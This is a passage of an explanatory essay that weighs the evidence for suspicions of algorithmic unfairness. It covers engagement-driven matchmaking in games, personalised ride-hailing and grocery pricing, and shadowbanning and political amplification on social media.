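Suppose Ann has just lost two matches and Ben has just won two. Ignore draws, and assume that quitting depends only on the last three results. If Ann wins, their risks of quitting add up to 7.6% (2.7% for her and 4.9% for him). If Ben wins, the total is 8.8% (5.1% for her and 3.7% for him). The expected total is 8.2% for an even match and 7.8% for one that Ann has an 80% chance of winning. To minimize quitting, the system would therefore pair Ann with a recent winner she will probably beat rather than with her equal. If a player complained that such a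 game made him lose after a winning streak, the complaint would have some basis.

Other games may show the opposite pattern. *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?*, by the matchmaking developer linxiagong, reports research in which a sudden win after a losing streak often made players less likely to return. A designer who followed those data alone might prolong players' losing streaks.

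The EA paper also explains that ordinary skill matching would be best if quitting depended only on the latest result and two players who drew were less likely to quit than a winner and a loser. The system should then aim for draws, which the authors assume are more common in even matches. In their data, however, about 20% of matches were draws whatever the gap in skill. Every other match had one winner and one loser, so the choice of opponents would make no difference if only the latest result mattered. Any benefit had to come from differences between players, such as their recent records.

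That benefit was small. The researchers built a simulation from 36.9 million matches among 1.68 million players and ran 10,000 rounds of matching for each size of waiting pool. With 500 players in the pool, an average of 261.2 played again within eight hours under their system, compared with 259.2 under skill matching and 259.7 under random pairing. Even under a system designed to drive players away, 258.2 played again. With 100 players, skill matching did slightly better than the new system. The researchers used the same model of quitting to choose the pairs and to decide who quit, so the simulation could not test whether real players would behave as the model predicted.

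### What a paper or patent proves about a live game

The paper is good evidence that EA was interested in this kind of matching and could build it. Chen and colleagues note that the system could maximise players' spending instead of their playing time. But they tested it only in simulation, and the paper does not show that any EA game used it.

A patent proves even less, because a company can patent an invention it never uses. In October 2017 Activision received a patent on matchmaking that encourages purchases. For example, the system might match a novice with an expert who uses a weapon the novice could buy. Activision said that a research team had filed the patent as exploratory work and that no game used the system.

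Some games have used engagement-based matching. *EnMatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning version in two live games. The suspicion that games are rigged is therefore plausible in general, but a player who suspects a particular game needs evidence about that game.

Three players tried to get such evidence in court. In November 2020 they sued EA in California, alleging that its FIFA, Madden NFL and NHL games secretly adjusted the difficulty of matches to get players to buy more packs of randomly chosen athletes. This practice, called dynamic difficulty adjustment, changes what happens during a match rather than who plays in it. The plaintiffs relied partly on EA's patent for such a system.

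The plaintiffs withdrew the suit in early 2021. EA said it had given them detailed technical information and let them speak to its engineers, and that this confirmed the games did not use the technology. The withdrawal is better evidence than EA's denial alone, since the plaintiffs had money to gain from continuing if the information had supported them. It is still far from conclusive, because people also drop lawsuits over cost or other legal obstacles, and the public never saw what EA showed the plaintiffs.

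### Activision's experiment

In early 2024 Activision ran a month-long A/B test in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. It loosened, but did not remove, the matchmaking limits on skill differences for half of its North American players and kept the normal settings for the other half. The looser limits allowed a larger gap between the best and worst players in a match, and allowed groups to join matches whose average skill was further from their own.

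Activision then divided the players into ten equal groups by skill and compared the treated players in each group with the untreated ones.

| Players, by skill | Returned within 14 days | Quit during a match | Lopsided matches | Kills per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20–30% | Fewer | More | More | Fewer |
| Most of those in between | Fewer | More | More | No significant change |
| Top 10% | More | Fewer | More | More |

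A lopsided match here is one won by more than 30 points in Team Deathmatch, a mode in which teams score by killing opponents. Quitting rose among 80% of players, and returning fell among 90%. Activision conceded that the effect on returning might look small, but argued that it would grow as weaker players left, because those just above them would become the new weakest players and leave too.

The experiment did not test that prediction, which would have taken much longer than a month. But Activision's other tests support the main result. When it tightened the skill limits instead, 90% of players quit less often, but strong players had a worse time, so it did not adopt the change. In an earlier game, it loosened the limits for everyone except the weakest 25%. Within two weeks, fewer people were playing and more were quitting matches.

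Activision sorted players by their average skill score during the test, which is a weakness because the looser matching could have affected those scores. Using scores from before the test would have avoided this problem. Still, with half of a continent's players in each version, chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

The test is good evidence that skill matching keeps most Call of Duty players in the game. Players had also alleged that the software arranges particular wins and losses for them or favours people who spend money, but the experiment did not test either claim. Activision states that its skill score uses only performance in matches, but checking for manipulation would require records of individual matches, including the skill scores and limits in force when the software made each one. An investigator could then look for any effect of earlier wins or purchases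 on a player's opponents that the scores and limits did not explain. EA's proposal also shows that keeping players is a different goal from treating them fairly.

Activision did not tell players that the test was running, which made the results more reliable because players who knew their group might have changed their behaviour. A treated player who complained that month about more lopsided matches was describing a real change, but because the test was secret, nobody on a forum could have confirmed it.

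### Fairness and retention on Lichess

A study used 5.4 million matches from the free chess site Lichess to test whether fair matches keep the most people playing. The researchers estimated how wins and losses affected people's chances of quitting, then calculated which pairings would keep the most people active over time. The best policy increased engagement by 4% to 6% compared with skill matching, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) summarised an early version in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, and *Management Science* published the full study in 2026.

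The researchers explain the policy with a simple model with two skill levels, in which players quit only after a losing streak. The software should match strong players who are one loss away from quitting with weak players who can lose a match without quitting. The strong players then win, and both groups keep playing. When there are too many weak players, some weak players who are close to quitting also face strong opponents. More people keep playing under this policy, but it deliberately gives some of them matches they will probably lose.

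These gains are also calculations, and Lichess did not try the policy on real players. The gains depend on the initial mix of players and ranged from about 3% to 7% in the alternatives that Chen and colleagues tested. Random pairing did worse than skill matching in every case, by between 1% and 8%, whereas in EA's simulation the two were nearly equal. The chess researchers also proved that the total benefit has a limit, because every player eventually leaves under any policy. This corrects a prediction in the EA paper that its system's advantage would compound with each round, reaching 15% after 20 matches.

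Anyone who suspects Lichess of manipulating its pairings can investigate, because the site publishes its code and a database of its games. Call of Duty players have only Activision's description of its matchmaking system.

### When true odds seem false

Players also distrust odds that a game displays. Many strategy games show the chance that an attack will succeed. A player who sees 90% tends to treat the attack as certain and feels cheated when it fails. Yet a player who makes 100 such attacks has about a 60% chance of missing twice in a row at some point.

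Sid Meier, the designer of the Civilization series, said in a 2010 talk that people testing Civilization Revolution objected when they lost a battle with three-to-one odds in their favour, but were happy to win when the same odds were against them. They also thought it wrong to lose two battles in a row at two to one, although this should happen one time in nine. His team changed the game to take the previous result into account.

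Other designers have displayed odds lower than the real ones without telling players. Jake Solomon, who led the design of XCOM 2, said that on the easier settings a displayed 85% chance of hitting was actually closer to 95%, to match how players felt about an 85% chance.

Several games in the Fire Emblem series display hit chances that differ from the real ones. The software draws two random numbers from 0 to 99 and counts a hit if their average is below the displayed chance. Averages cluster around the middle, so high chances become higher and low ones lower. For example, the real chance is 98.1% when the game displays 90%, and 2.1% when it displays 10%. The rule applies to both sides, but it usually helps the player, whose characters tend to have high chances of hitting while their enemies have low ones.

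These games secretly give players better odds than they state, and players generally find them fairer as a result. This hurts nobody because the opponent is the computer. In a match between two people, the same hidden help would take wins away from one of them.

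## Do ride-hailing and delivery apps charge some customers more?

Passengers can't pool their results as easily as players of a game, because each ride-hailing fare applies to one trip at one moment, and only the person who requested it sees it. Uber and Lyft, the two largest US ride-hailing companies, use dynamic pricing, so their fares rise and fall with supply and demand for everyone. Many passengers suspect them of also using personalised pricing, in which a price or discount depends on data about the customer.

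### Low batteries and premium cards

The persistent suspicion that Uber charges more when a phone's battery is low goes back to a remark by Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research. In 2016 he told an NPR podcast that people were much more likely to accept surge pricing, the higher fares Uber charges at busy times, when their phones were about to die. He added that Uber "absolutely" did not use this to raise prices, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Uber knows your phone battery is dying and more*. Uber's app apparently read the battery level to decide when to enter power-saving mode.

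So Uber had the data and a possible motive to charge passengers more when their batteries were low. The remark does not even establish that a low battery makes people accept higher fares. Batteries tend to run down late in the evening, when passengers may have fewer other ways to get home, so the hour could explain both the low batteries and the willingness to pay more.

*Uber riders complain they were charged more for paying with Amex cards* (Gioino, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which the Belgian newspaper Dernière Heure compared fares on two phones in Brussels. The fare was €17.56 on the phone with 12% battery and €16.60 on the one with 84%. With only one pair of phones tested, this difference of about 6% can't be distinguished from ordinary variation unless identical phones almost always show the same fare.

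Uber told Gioino in April 2026 that it does not use battery information to set prices or promotions. It repeated the denial about prices that June in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026). Ten years of consistent denials are some evidence that Uber is telling the truth, because a former employee or a regulator could expose a lie. But Uber has not opened its pricing software to outside inspection, and nobody appears to have published a test with enough pairs of phones to detect a difference of a few per cent. The claim is therefore unproven, but it can't be ruled out. Anyone with two phones could find a surcharge of 50%, so one that large would probably have come to light by now, but one of 3% could easily have escaped notice.

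More recently, some riders have come to suspect that fares depend on the payment card. In a video that spread widely in 2026, an Uber ride in Atlanta cost $33.05 with an American Express card selected and $20.33 after the rider switched to a Visa card. The first fare is 63% higher, but demand may have changed between the two quotes. A Reddit user ran a slightly better test by also switching back. An airport fare rose by $12 to $16 with an American Express card and fell again with Visa. A steady rise in demand would not explain the fall, but the fare could have gone up and down on its own if it changes every few seconds. The user would have to switch back and forth many times to rule that out.

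Uber denies using the brand of a customer's card to set prices. Lyft's head of ride-hailing denies that Lyft uses it to set the base fare, the fare before any discount, but says that holders of one premium Chase card may get a partner discount (Patil (2026), in *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing*). Two Lyft passengers can therefore pay different amounts because of their cards, even if the base fare does not depend on the card.

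### Surge prices in 2015

Outsiders once had a much clearer view of Uber's pricing. For *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Chen, Mislove and Wilson of Northeastern University emulated 43 copies of the Uber app. Each copy sent Uber's servers the same messages as a real phone, but reported a location the researchers had chosen. They spread these locations across midtown Manhattan and downtown San Francisco and collected four weeks of data.

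Every five seconds, each emulated phone requested data on nearby cars, the expected wait and the surge multiplier (the number by which Uber multiplied the normal fare). The researchers also tested their car-counting method on a public database of New York taxi trips, where they could check the answer, and found that it captured the vast majority of the fleet, WFSU reported. They also ran an A/A test, in which they put all the emulated phones at the same spot and confirmed that they received the same information.

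Uber did not publish the boundaries of its surge areas, so researchers worked them out by requesting the surge multiplier at many points and grouping neighbouring points where it always changed together. Each area had its own multiplier, so a passenger near a boundary could sometimes save money by walking a few blocks. Uber recalculated the multipliers every five minutes, and many surges ended within minutes.

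In the later part of the data, a phone would sometimes receive the multiplier from the previous five-minute period for about 20 or 30 seconds, while others in the same area received the current one. Uber's engineers told the researchers that a bug was sending outdated multipliers to random users.

If the multiplier had just risen from 1 to 1.5, two friends standing together might have seen different fares, one $20 and the other $30. They would have been right that Uber was charging them differently. The cause was a malfunction, though they might naturally have blamed something about their accounts. The researchers could identify the malfunction because they had a reading every five seconds and could match each odd value to an earlier one.

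The team could not publish its data because of Uber's terms of service. Around 2016, Uber also began showing a single upfront price, which its software calculates for each trip, instead of multiplying a known rate by a visible number. An outsider who sees only that price can't tell how much of it comes from the surge.

### What 174 volunteers saw in 2026

*Different Prices for the Same Ride* describes a large test under the new system by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. In March and April 2026, 174 volunteers checked fares on more than 40 routes. Most of the evidence comes from 30 "virtual" routes in 17 states, half on Uber and half on Lyft, where volunteers looked up a fare and took a screenshot without booking. They generally checked within six minutes of each other, and often within the same minute.

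On each of the 30 routes, the volunteers saw at least two groups of prices that were 5% or more apart. The median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4%, and on several routes the highest price was more than double the lowest. For an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City, about half of the 55 volunteers would have paid roughly $40, but seven saw fares below $31 and at least one saw a fare of about $65. The organisation also tested real rides in Portland, Oregon, where ten people who bought the same trip to the airport paid eight different prices.

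Discounts made the differences in what people would have paid much larger. In the Phoenix area, 18 volunteers recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m. Their starting fares ranged from about $55 to $60, a gap of 9%. Thirteen of them got a discount, and the final prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38%. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, starting fares differed by 16%, but final prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99 after discounts.

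Both companies acknowledge that they use personal data to choose discounts, but they deny personalising the base fare. Consumer Reports does not dispute that denial, but questions whether market conditions alone can explain the differences it found. A passenger who doesn't get a discount pays more than one who does, so if the company used personal data to choose who got it, the company personalised the final price.

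Consumer Reports cites a 2017 study in which two University of Chicago professors estimated that personalised pricing could raise one company's profits by 55% while lowering prices for more than 60% of its customers. The other customers would pay more, usually without knowing it.

The test did not control for the number of drivers nearby, estimated arrival times, the route the software chose, changes in traffic, the precision of each rider's location or network delays. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the reporter Derek Kravitz said the volunteers also differed in whether they had location services on and whether they belonged to Uber One, a paid membership scheme. Consumer Reports does not believe that the missing controls substantively affected its findings. But they limit what Consumer Reports can conclude about the cause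 of the price differences, because Uber and Lyft cite several of the same factors to explain them.

### The dispute over the fares

Uber objects most to the phrase "the same ride". Its fares can change within seconds, but a screenshot shows the time only to the minute. Uber also holds a fare for a while to give the customer time to decide. Two screenshots from 5:47 may therefore show fares calculated at different moments.

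Consumer Reports and the experts it consulted reply that many riders saw identical or nearly identical prices. On a trip from Manhattan to Queens, 17 people saw fares between $47.94 and $47.96. On a Florida route, 40 people saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. If the price had been drifting constantly, dozens of requests spread over several minutes would have been very unlikely to match to within a few cents. This is good evidence that the software had a common starting price for those riders. Keith Chen, who helped create Uber's surge pricing and now teaches at UCLA, agreed that the data showed a baseline.

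The matching prices don't explain why other people saw different ones. On the Atlanta route, 37 volunteers recorded their fares at 8:26 p.m. Before discounts, some saw $12.92 or $12.94 and the rest saw $14.99. Lyft might have changed the price once during that minute, or it might have treated two groups of customers differently.

Knowing the exact second of each request would help to decide between these explanations. If the price had changed once, everyone who asked before a certain second would have got one fare, and everyone who asked later the other. If people who asked at the same second got different fares, a change in the market could not be the reason, but an outdated price like those of 2015 could still explain the difference.

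Uber also attributes fare differences to location. Phone GPS is imprecise enough that two phones side by side can appear up to 32 feet apart, which can change the pickup point and the expected route. This could produce small fare differences, but many fares matched, which suggests that it often has no effect.

Lyft has a different explanation. According to Patil, when many people check the same route at once, its software treats this as a surge in demand and changes the price. If so, the test itself created some of the differences it measured. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers behind the 2015 audit, doubted that a few dozen people could have affected prices so dramatically, since most of the places the volunteers chose were large and busy. Patil runs the system and is probably right about the mechanism, but he gives no figure for the size of the effect. Outsiders could estimate it by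 having five volunteers check similar routes on some occasions and 50 on others. If Lyft is right, starting fares should be higher with 50.

Uber's stronger statistical objection is that the gap between the highest and lowest price depends heavily on a few unusual values. In the partial data Uber received, over 80% of starting fares were within 5% of the median for their route. If fares were normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 4%, and two riders' fares would differ by about 4% on average. With the same pricing, the highest fare among 50 riders would typically be about 19% above the lowest, so a large group of volunteers would almost always produce a large gap.

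Still, 19% is less than half of the 42.4% that Consumer Reports found. Discounts probably account for much of the gap. The calculation is also only a rough guide, because real fares cluster and include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. A better headline figure would have been the typical difference in fare between two randomly chosen riders, before and after discounts.

### What Uber could see

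The dispute also showed how much Uber records. In its comment of 16 June 2026, Uber complained that Consumer Reports had shared only partial and anonymised data, which Uber could not match with its own databases. On 25 June, Uber wrote that it had used the data to identify the volunteers and look up their fares. Kravitz said, according to The Capitol Forum's transcript, that Uber had traced all 174 people and found what they had looked at without booking.

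Uber reported three mistakes. Two volunteers had entered a wrong address, and another had checked Uber Reserve, a service for booking ahead that usually costs more. Consumer Reports removed the affected prices. Removing five prices from the Reserve user lowered the median gap from 49.8% to 42.4%. That supports Uber's complaint about unusual values, since one person's error had changed the result for all 30 routes by more than seven percentage points.

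Uber had a strong reason to look for errors, and it found three among hundreds of prices. The screenshots therefore seem to be a largely accurate record of what people saw, even if their meaning is disputed.

Uber presumably also has records of when the volunteers made their requests and what conditions its software used to price them. If small differences in time and location explain the gaps, these records should show it. Uber used its records to correct the volunteers but did not publish an explanation of why each fare differed. Publishing raw logs would create privacy problems, but Uber could have let an independent researcher inspect them. The screenshots might also allow a rough test of the battery claim, since phones usually display their charge at the top of the screen, but the published article does not include one.

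### Discounts that may not be discounts

Nearly half of the prices in the test came with an advertised discount. Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of these discounts to be fake, up from 10.8% before the corrections. In a July letter to the FTC, it explained that it counted a discount as fake if the reduced price was still higher than the median undiscounted price for the same ride (Consumer Reports, 2026).

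Uber responds with the example of a route where the median fare is $10 but one trip costs $12 at that moment. A $1 discount lowers that fare to $11, so the passenger saves a dollar, but the test would classify the discount as fake. Patil makes a similar argument for Lyft, where a discount might apply to a fare at 2:00 and the base fare might have fallen by 2:03.

This objection has some merit. If honest starting fares have the same standard deviation of 4%, about 9% of genuine 5% discounts would still leave a price above the median, compared with about 0.2% of genuine 10% discounts. Some of the 12.4% could therefore be false alarms, and their share depends on how many of the discounts were small.

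The matching fares are harder for the companies to explain. On the Florida route, a volunteer named Tessa saw a crossed-out price of $82.08 and a fare of $65.95. Forty other riders on that route saw nearly the same fare, and at least one of them, Chuck, saw no discount. It would be a strange coincidence if the market had raised Tessa's fare by $16.13 and a real discount had then removed the same amount. On a short trip in Miami, 19 of the 24 riders who were promised a discount saw fares within a dollar of the $14.95 that another rider saw without one.

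Tessa's screen also showed the message "Fares lower than usual". Uber says this message compares the current fare with past ones and does not advertise a discount. That would explain why she had the same final price as the other riders, since none of them had received a discount. But it would not explain why Tessa saw a message about market conditions when Chuck apparently did not, unless conditions changed between their requests.

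Uber's explanation also shifts the dispute from how it calculates prices to what passengers understand. Many people would assume a crossed-out price is what they would otherwise have paid. Uber could use its past prices to show whether $82.08 was really the usual fare. The test is good evidence that some advertised savings were misleading, but weaker evidence that 12.4% of them were.

### Instacart's price experiments

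Grocery prices are easier to compare, because a shop has no reason to change the price of bananas from one second to the next. If two people order from the same shop at the same time, ordinary price changes should cause almost no difference between the prices they see. In 2025 Consumer Reports and two campaign groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested Instacart, an American grocery delivery app. They had 437 volunteers in four cities look up the same items from the same shops at the same time.

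About three quarters of the items had more than one price. The highest price for an item was as much as 23% above the lowest. Some items had five prices, including a bunch of bananas that Kravitz mentioned in The Capitol Forum's transcript.

Instacart attributed the differences to price tests that retailers were running on its platform. It said the tests assigned customers to prices at random, without using personal data. In a letter to Costco, Instacart had called the practice "smart rounding", according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026). In December 2025, about two weeks after the investigation appeared, Instacart announced that it would end these tests of item prices.

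The volunteers proved that Instacart customers were charged different prices for the same food, and the company confirmed that an A/B test was the cause. Neither established that Instacart had picked out particular people to pay more. But some customers still paid more because they were randomly assigned higher prices in a test they didn't know about and couldn't decline. Kravitz found that people disliked being in such a test even when they were in the group with the lower price.

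The dispute over Instacart ended much faster than the one over Uber and Lyft, partly because Instacart could not attribute its price differences to real-time supply and demand. A passenger's fare may reasonably depend on how far away the nearest driver is, but nothing comparable could explain five prices for the same bananas in the same shop.

### Fares by neighbourhood in Chicago

An app could charge some groups more even with no information about the individual customer, because fares can depend on location and neighbourhoods differ in wealth and race. Patil lists a trip's origin and destination among the things that determine Lyft's base fare.

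Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to hand over trip records, which the city publishes. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2021) compared fares from about 100 million of these trips, taken in 2018 and 2019, with census data on the places where they began and ended. Fares per mile were higher for neighbourhoods with more non-white residents or more poverty, and for those with younger or better-educated residents. Of the four factors, age had the strongest association with fares.

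The mix of neighbourhoods with higher fares makes it less likely that the apps are simply exploiting poor passengers. Young and highly educated neighbourhoods may have more demand for rides. Poorer ones may have fewer drivers nearby, and a shortage raises fares under dynamic pricing. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighbourhood demographics, according to Consumer Reports. The researchers did not know who was in each car, so they could not show that a Black passenger paid more than a white one for the same trip.

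The finding about places still matters despite Lyft's criticism. If residents of one area regularly pay more per mile, the difference costs them money whatever their own race or income. Whether it is unfair depends on the cause. A higher fare is related to the service if it brings more drivers to an area with too few, but not if it depends on what residents will tolerate.

The public records are too coarse to separate these causes. To protect passengers' privacy, Chicago rounds each fare to the nearest $2.50 and each start time to the nearest 15 minutes, and gives only approximate locations, so the study couldn't compare two requests from the same street corner at the same moment. It still concluded that two riders were unlikely to get the same fare even if they asked "milliseconds apart in the same location". The clusters of matching prices that the volunteers found in 2026 are evidence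 against that conclusion.

### What drivers' records show

Passengers see what they pay and drivers see what they earn, but neither normally sees how the company divides the money. In Portland, Consumer Reports brought volunteer passengers and drivers together and compared their receipts. On six trips by one Uber driver, $66.73 went to him and $58.41 to Uber, not counting government fees. Overall, the companies kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare.

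Uber and Lyft put their shares far lower, at around 20% and 14%. Most of the disagreement is about insurance, which the companies subtract before calculating their shares. If a company keeps $45 of a $100 fare and spends $25 of that on insurance, its share is 45% before insurance and 20% after. Uber also objects that its share looked unusually large because the drivers were waiting beside their passengers and so earned almost nothing for travelling to the pickup. This is a good reason not to treat the Portland trips as average.

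Drivers' records from ordinary work avoid this problem. In the UK, drivers can use data protection law to request the data Uber holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford worked with drivers and trade union organisers to collect records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. Their paper, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, compares the drivers' pay before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing for them in 2023. Before then, Uber took a fixed commission of 25%. Under the new system, its software set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

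Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it was more than half. Drivers' average hourly earnings before costs, adjusted for inflation, fell from about £22 to £19. They also spent more time waiting for work, their pay became less predictable, and the differences between drivers grew.

The figures for Uber's share are strong evidence because they come from Uber's own records of individual trips and do not depend on a model. The fall in hourly earnings is harder to attribute to the new system, because earnings also depend on how many drivers are working and how many people want rides, and there was no comparable group of drivers who kept the old terms. The 258 drivers chose to request their data and may not have been typical. But following drivers over several years is more informative than collecting complaints at one time, since it shows what they earned before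 they had this grievance.

Drivers also suspect that Uber offers different people different pay for the same trip, depending on what they have accepted in the past. The Oxford data show growing inequality, which would fit that suspicion but could also result from differences in hours, areas and luck. A trip record normally covers only the driver who took the job, so a researcher testing the suspicion would also need the offers Uber made to other drivers for the same trip, including those they refused.

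On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered Uber, Lyft, Instacart, DoorDash and five other companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and, if they employ gig workers, to set pay (Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The orders begin a study and do not accuse any company of breaking the law. Each company has 45 days to respond, so the first answers are due around mid-December.

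## Do social media feeds suppress or favour some users?

A ride-hailing passenger can see the fare, but someone who posts on social media can't see whose feeds show the post. She sees only a count of views and likes. That count can fall for many reasons other than suppression, so users can easily suspect suppression that is hard to prove.

### What platforms mean by a shadowban

In July 2018, journalists noticed that Twitter's search box did not suggest some prominent Republicans when people typed their names. Twitter, now X, denied that it shadowbanned anyone. It defined the practice as making someone's content "undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it". Anyone could still find the Republicans' posts by visiting their profiles, so the denial was true under that definition. But Twitter also said that it ranked accounts lower if it thought they were acting in bad faith. Many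 users would call that a shadowban, because the platform reduced an account's reach without telling its owner.

Twitter called the missing suggestions a bug, and that September its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told a US House committee that it had affected 600,000 accounts. The software had worked as written, but it rated accounts partly by how their followers behaved, which Twitter later decided was unfair.

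Platforms now commonly reduce the reach of "borderline" posts, which are offensive but break no rule. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) notes that platforms typically tell neither the author nor the reader. It also describes an earlier study of Facebook, in which commenters became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one and notified them, but hiding comments silently had no significant effect. An author who doesn't know about the penalty has no reason to act differently, like an iPhone owner who didn't know about the battery.

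### Was it a bug?

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested Twitter's explanation on more than 2.5 million profiles. Their software checked each account for three restrictions visible to outsiders. A suggestion ban keeps the account out of the search box's suggestions. A search ban keeps the account out of the results even when someone searches for its exact name. A ghost ban hides the account's posts in conversations behind a notice that they are unavailable.

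An account that fails one of these checks has lost visibility, whatever the reason. The checks would miss other reductions, such as a lower position in followers' feeds, so more accounts could have lost visibility than the results show.

The researchers started from four groups of accounts and followed replies and retweets to the accounts around them. In April 2020, they found restrictions on 2.34% of the accounts around randomly chosen users, 1.97% around known bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French National Assembly.

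They then compared the restrictions with what a random bug would produce. If a bug hit every account with the same 2.34% probability, a network of 703 accounts should contain about 16 restricted ones. One such network contained about 319, which would happen by chance with a probability below 10^-300. Users who had interacted with a restricted account were also about four times as likely as average to be restricted themselves. Nearly every account with a ghost ban also had a search ban, but only 9% of those with a suggestion ban had a ghost ban. Penalties that became more severe for repeat offenders would produce this pattern.

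The audit confirmed the effect for thousands of accounts and ruled out one cause, a bug that affects accounts at random. But many bugs are not random. The 2018 fault that Dorsey described depended on who followed an account, so it would also have produced clusters of restricted accounts, as would a spam filter that caught groups of automated accounts. Le Merrer and colleagues did not examine what people had posted, and their data can't show whether Twitter intended any of the restrictions.

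Jaidka, Churina and colleagues, in *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, sampled Twitter users from 1,607 US counties and tested their accounts for restrictions six times between June 2020 and June 2021. Of more than 25,000 accounts, 6.2% were restricted at least once. This is higher than the French team's figure partly because Jaidka and colleagues tested repeatedly and counted a fourth restriction, which hid replies behind a "show more replies" button.

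Twitter was more likely to restrict accounts that behaved like bots, posted very often or were uncivil. Hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with restrictions in 2020 but not in 2021. A user who complained in 2020 could have been right about the effect, even though someone checking a year later would not have found it. The association doesn't prove that Twitter targeted those causes, because a burst of posting during the 2020 protests might have triggered a spam filter.

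### Twitter's internal records

In December 2022, outsiders got their first direct evidence of intent to suppress some users. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter that October, gave several journalists access to internal records, which they published as the "Twitter Files". One of them, Bari Weiss, posted screenshots of a staff tool that displayed labels on individual accounts. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns, was labelled "Trends Blacklist", the conservative commentator Dan Bongino "Search Blacklist", and the activist Charlie Kirk "Do Not Amplify". Twitter's staff called these restrictions "visibility filtering".

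The labels showed that Twitter had deliberately limited these accounts' reach, which no outside test could have established. The labels did not show how much reach each account lost, or whether Twitter treated conservatives more harshly than others. The journalists chose which examples to publish, so a test for political bias would need the full list of labelled accounts, the reasons for each label, and the accounts that had done the same things without being labelled.

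Musk kept the practice of limiting the reach of some posts, and openly described the policy as "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach". In April 2023, Twitter said it would start visibly labelling some of the posts it restricted. A labelled post is not shadowbanned, because its author can see the restriction, but the restriction may still be unfair.

### How users look for proof

*Shadowbanning* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024) describes a study of marginalised social media users who believed platforms were suppressing their posts. For their paper, *"What are you doing, TikTok?"*, the researchers surveyed and interviewed people of different races, genders and sexual orientations. Many had tested each other's suspicions and shared the results, a practice the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation".

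The value of users' own investigations into shadowbans depends on what they check. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey of people who thought they had been shadowbanned, in which 44% had inferred it from a drop in engagement and 42% had looked for their posts from a second account. Looking from a second account is a good test for a search ban, and friends can repeat it. A drop in engagement has too many other possible causes to be a good test.

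The Michigan researchers advise platforms to explain why they suppress certain kinds of content and to validate users' experiences instead of denying them. Platforms should confirm real restrictions. But if a post did badly and nobody restricted it, the platform should say so, though the user will have little reason to believe a company that has denied real restrictions before.

### Half a million view counts on TikTok

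Even a very large set of view counts can mislead. In April 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay recorded hourly figures for 2,753 videos from 67 TikTok accounts on opposing sides of three political disputes. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent, they found differences in reach between the sides that would almost never arise by chance. On Israel and Palestine, for example, the probability was below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

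But the readings were not independent. A video's view count at 3 p.m. is almost the same as at 2 p.m., so the second reading adds little information. The 173,050 readings for videos on the three topics carried about as much information as 960 separate videos, and the videos came from only a few dozen accounts. When the researchers compared accounts instead of readings, the differences disappeared.

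They also ran a version of an A/A test, randomly reassigning the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times. This removes any real difference between the sides, yet the analysis of hourly readings still found one 95% of the time. The comparison of accounts found one about 4% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance.

The better analysis has little power to detect small effects. If the two sides did not differ, a randomly chosen pro-Trump account would have higher reach per follower than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account half the time. In the sample, this happened about 54% of the time, but the margin of error extends to about 75%. The study therefore makes very strong suppression unlikely among these accounts but leaves moderate suppression possible. View counts also depend on both TikTok's decisions and the audience's, so even a clear difference would not have established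 the cause.

### Twitter's own experiment

Complaints about political bias usually compare one side's reach with the other's, but the two sides have different followers and post different things. Twitter could make a better comparison because, when it introduced a personalised home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This control group included nearly two million daily users.

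Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared users who had the personalised feed between April and August 2020 with a control group who did not. They counted how many people in each group saw posts by national legislators in seven countries. If a party's posts reached 10% of the control group and 20% of the group with the personalised feed, its amplification was 100%.

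In six of the seven countries, the personalised feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where the feed amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In the UK, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. The difference in Germany was not significant. The feed did not favour the far left or far right over moderate parties.

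Among individual politicians, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification. This can be consistent with the result for parties because politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two parties might each have two politicians, all of whom reach 10 people on the old feed and 20 on the personalised feed, an amplification of 100%. If the first party's politicians share the same 10 readers on the old feed but have no readers in common on the personalised feed, the party's total reach rises from 10 people to 40, an amplification of 300%. If the second party's politicians have no readers in common on the old feed but share the same 20 on the personalised feed, the party's total reach stays at 20, so it has no amplification.

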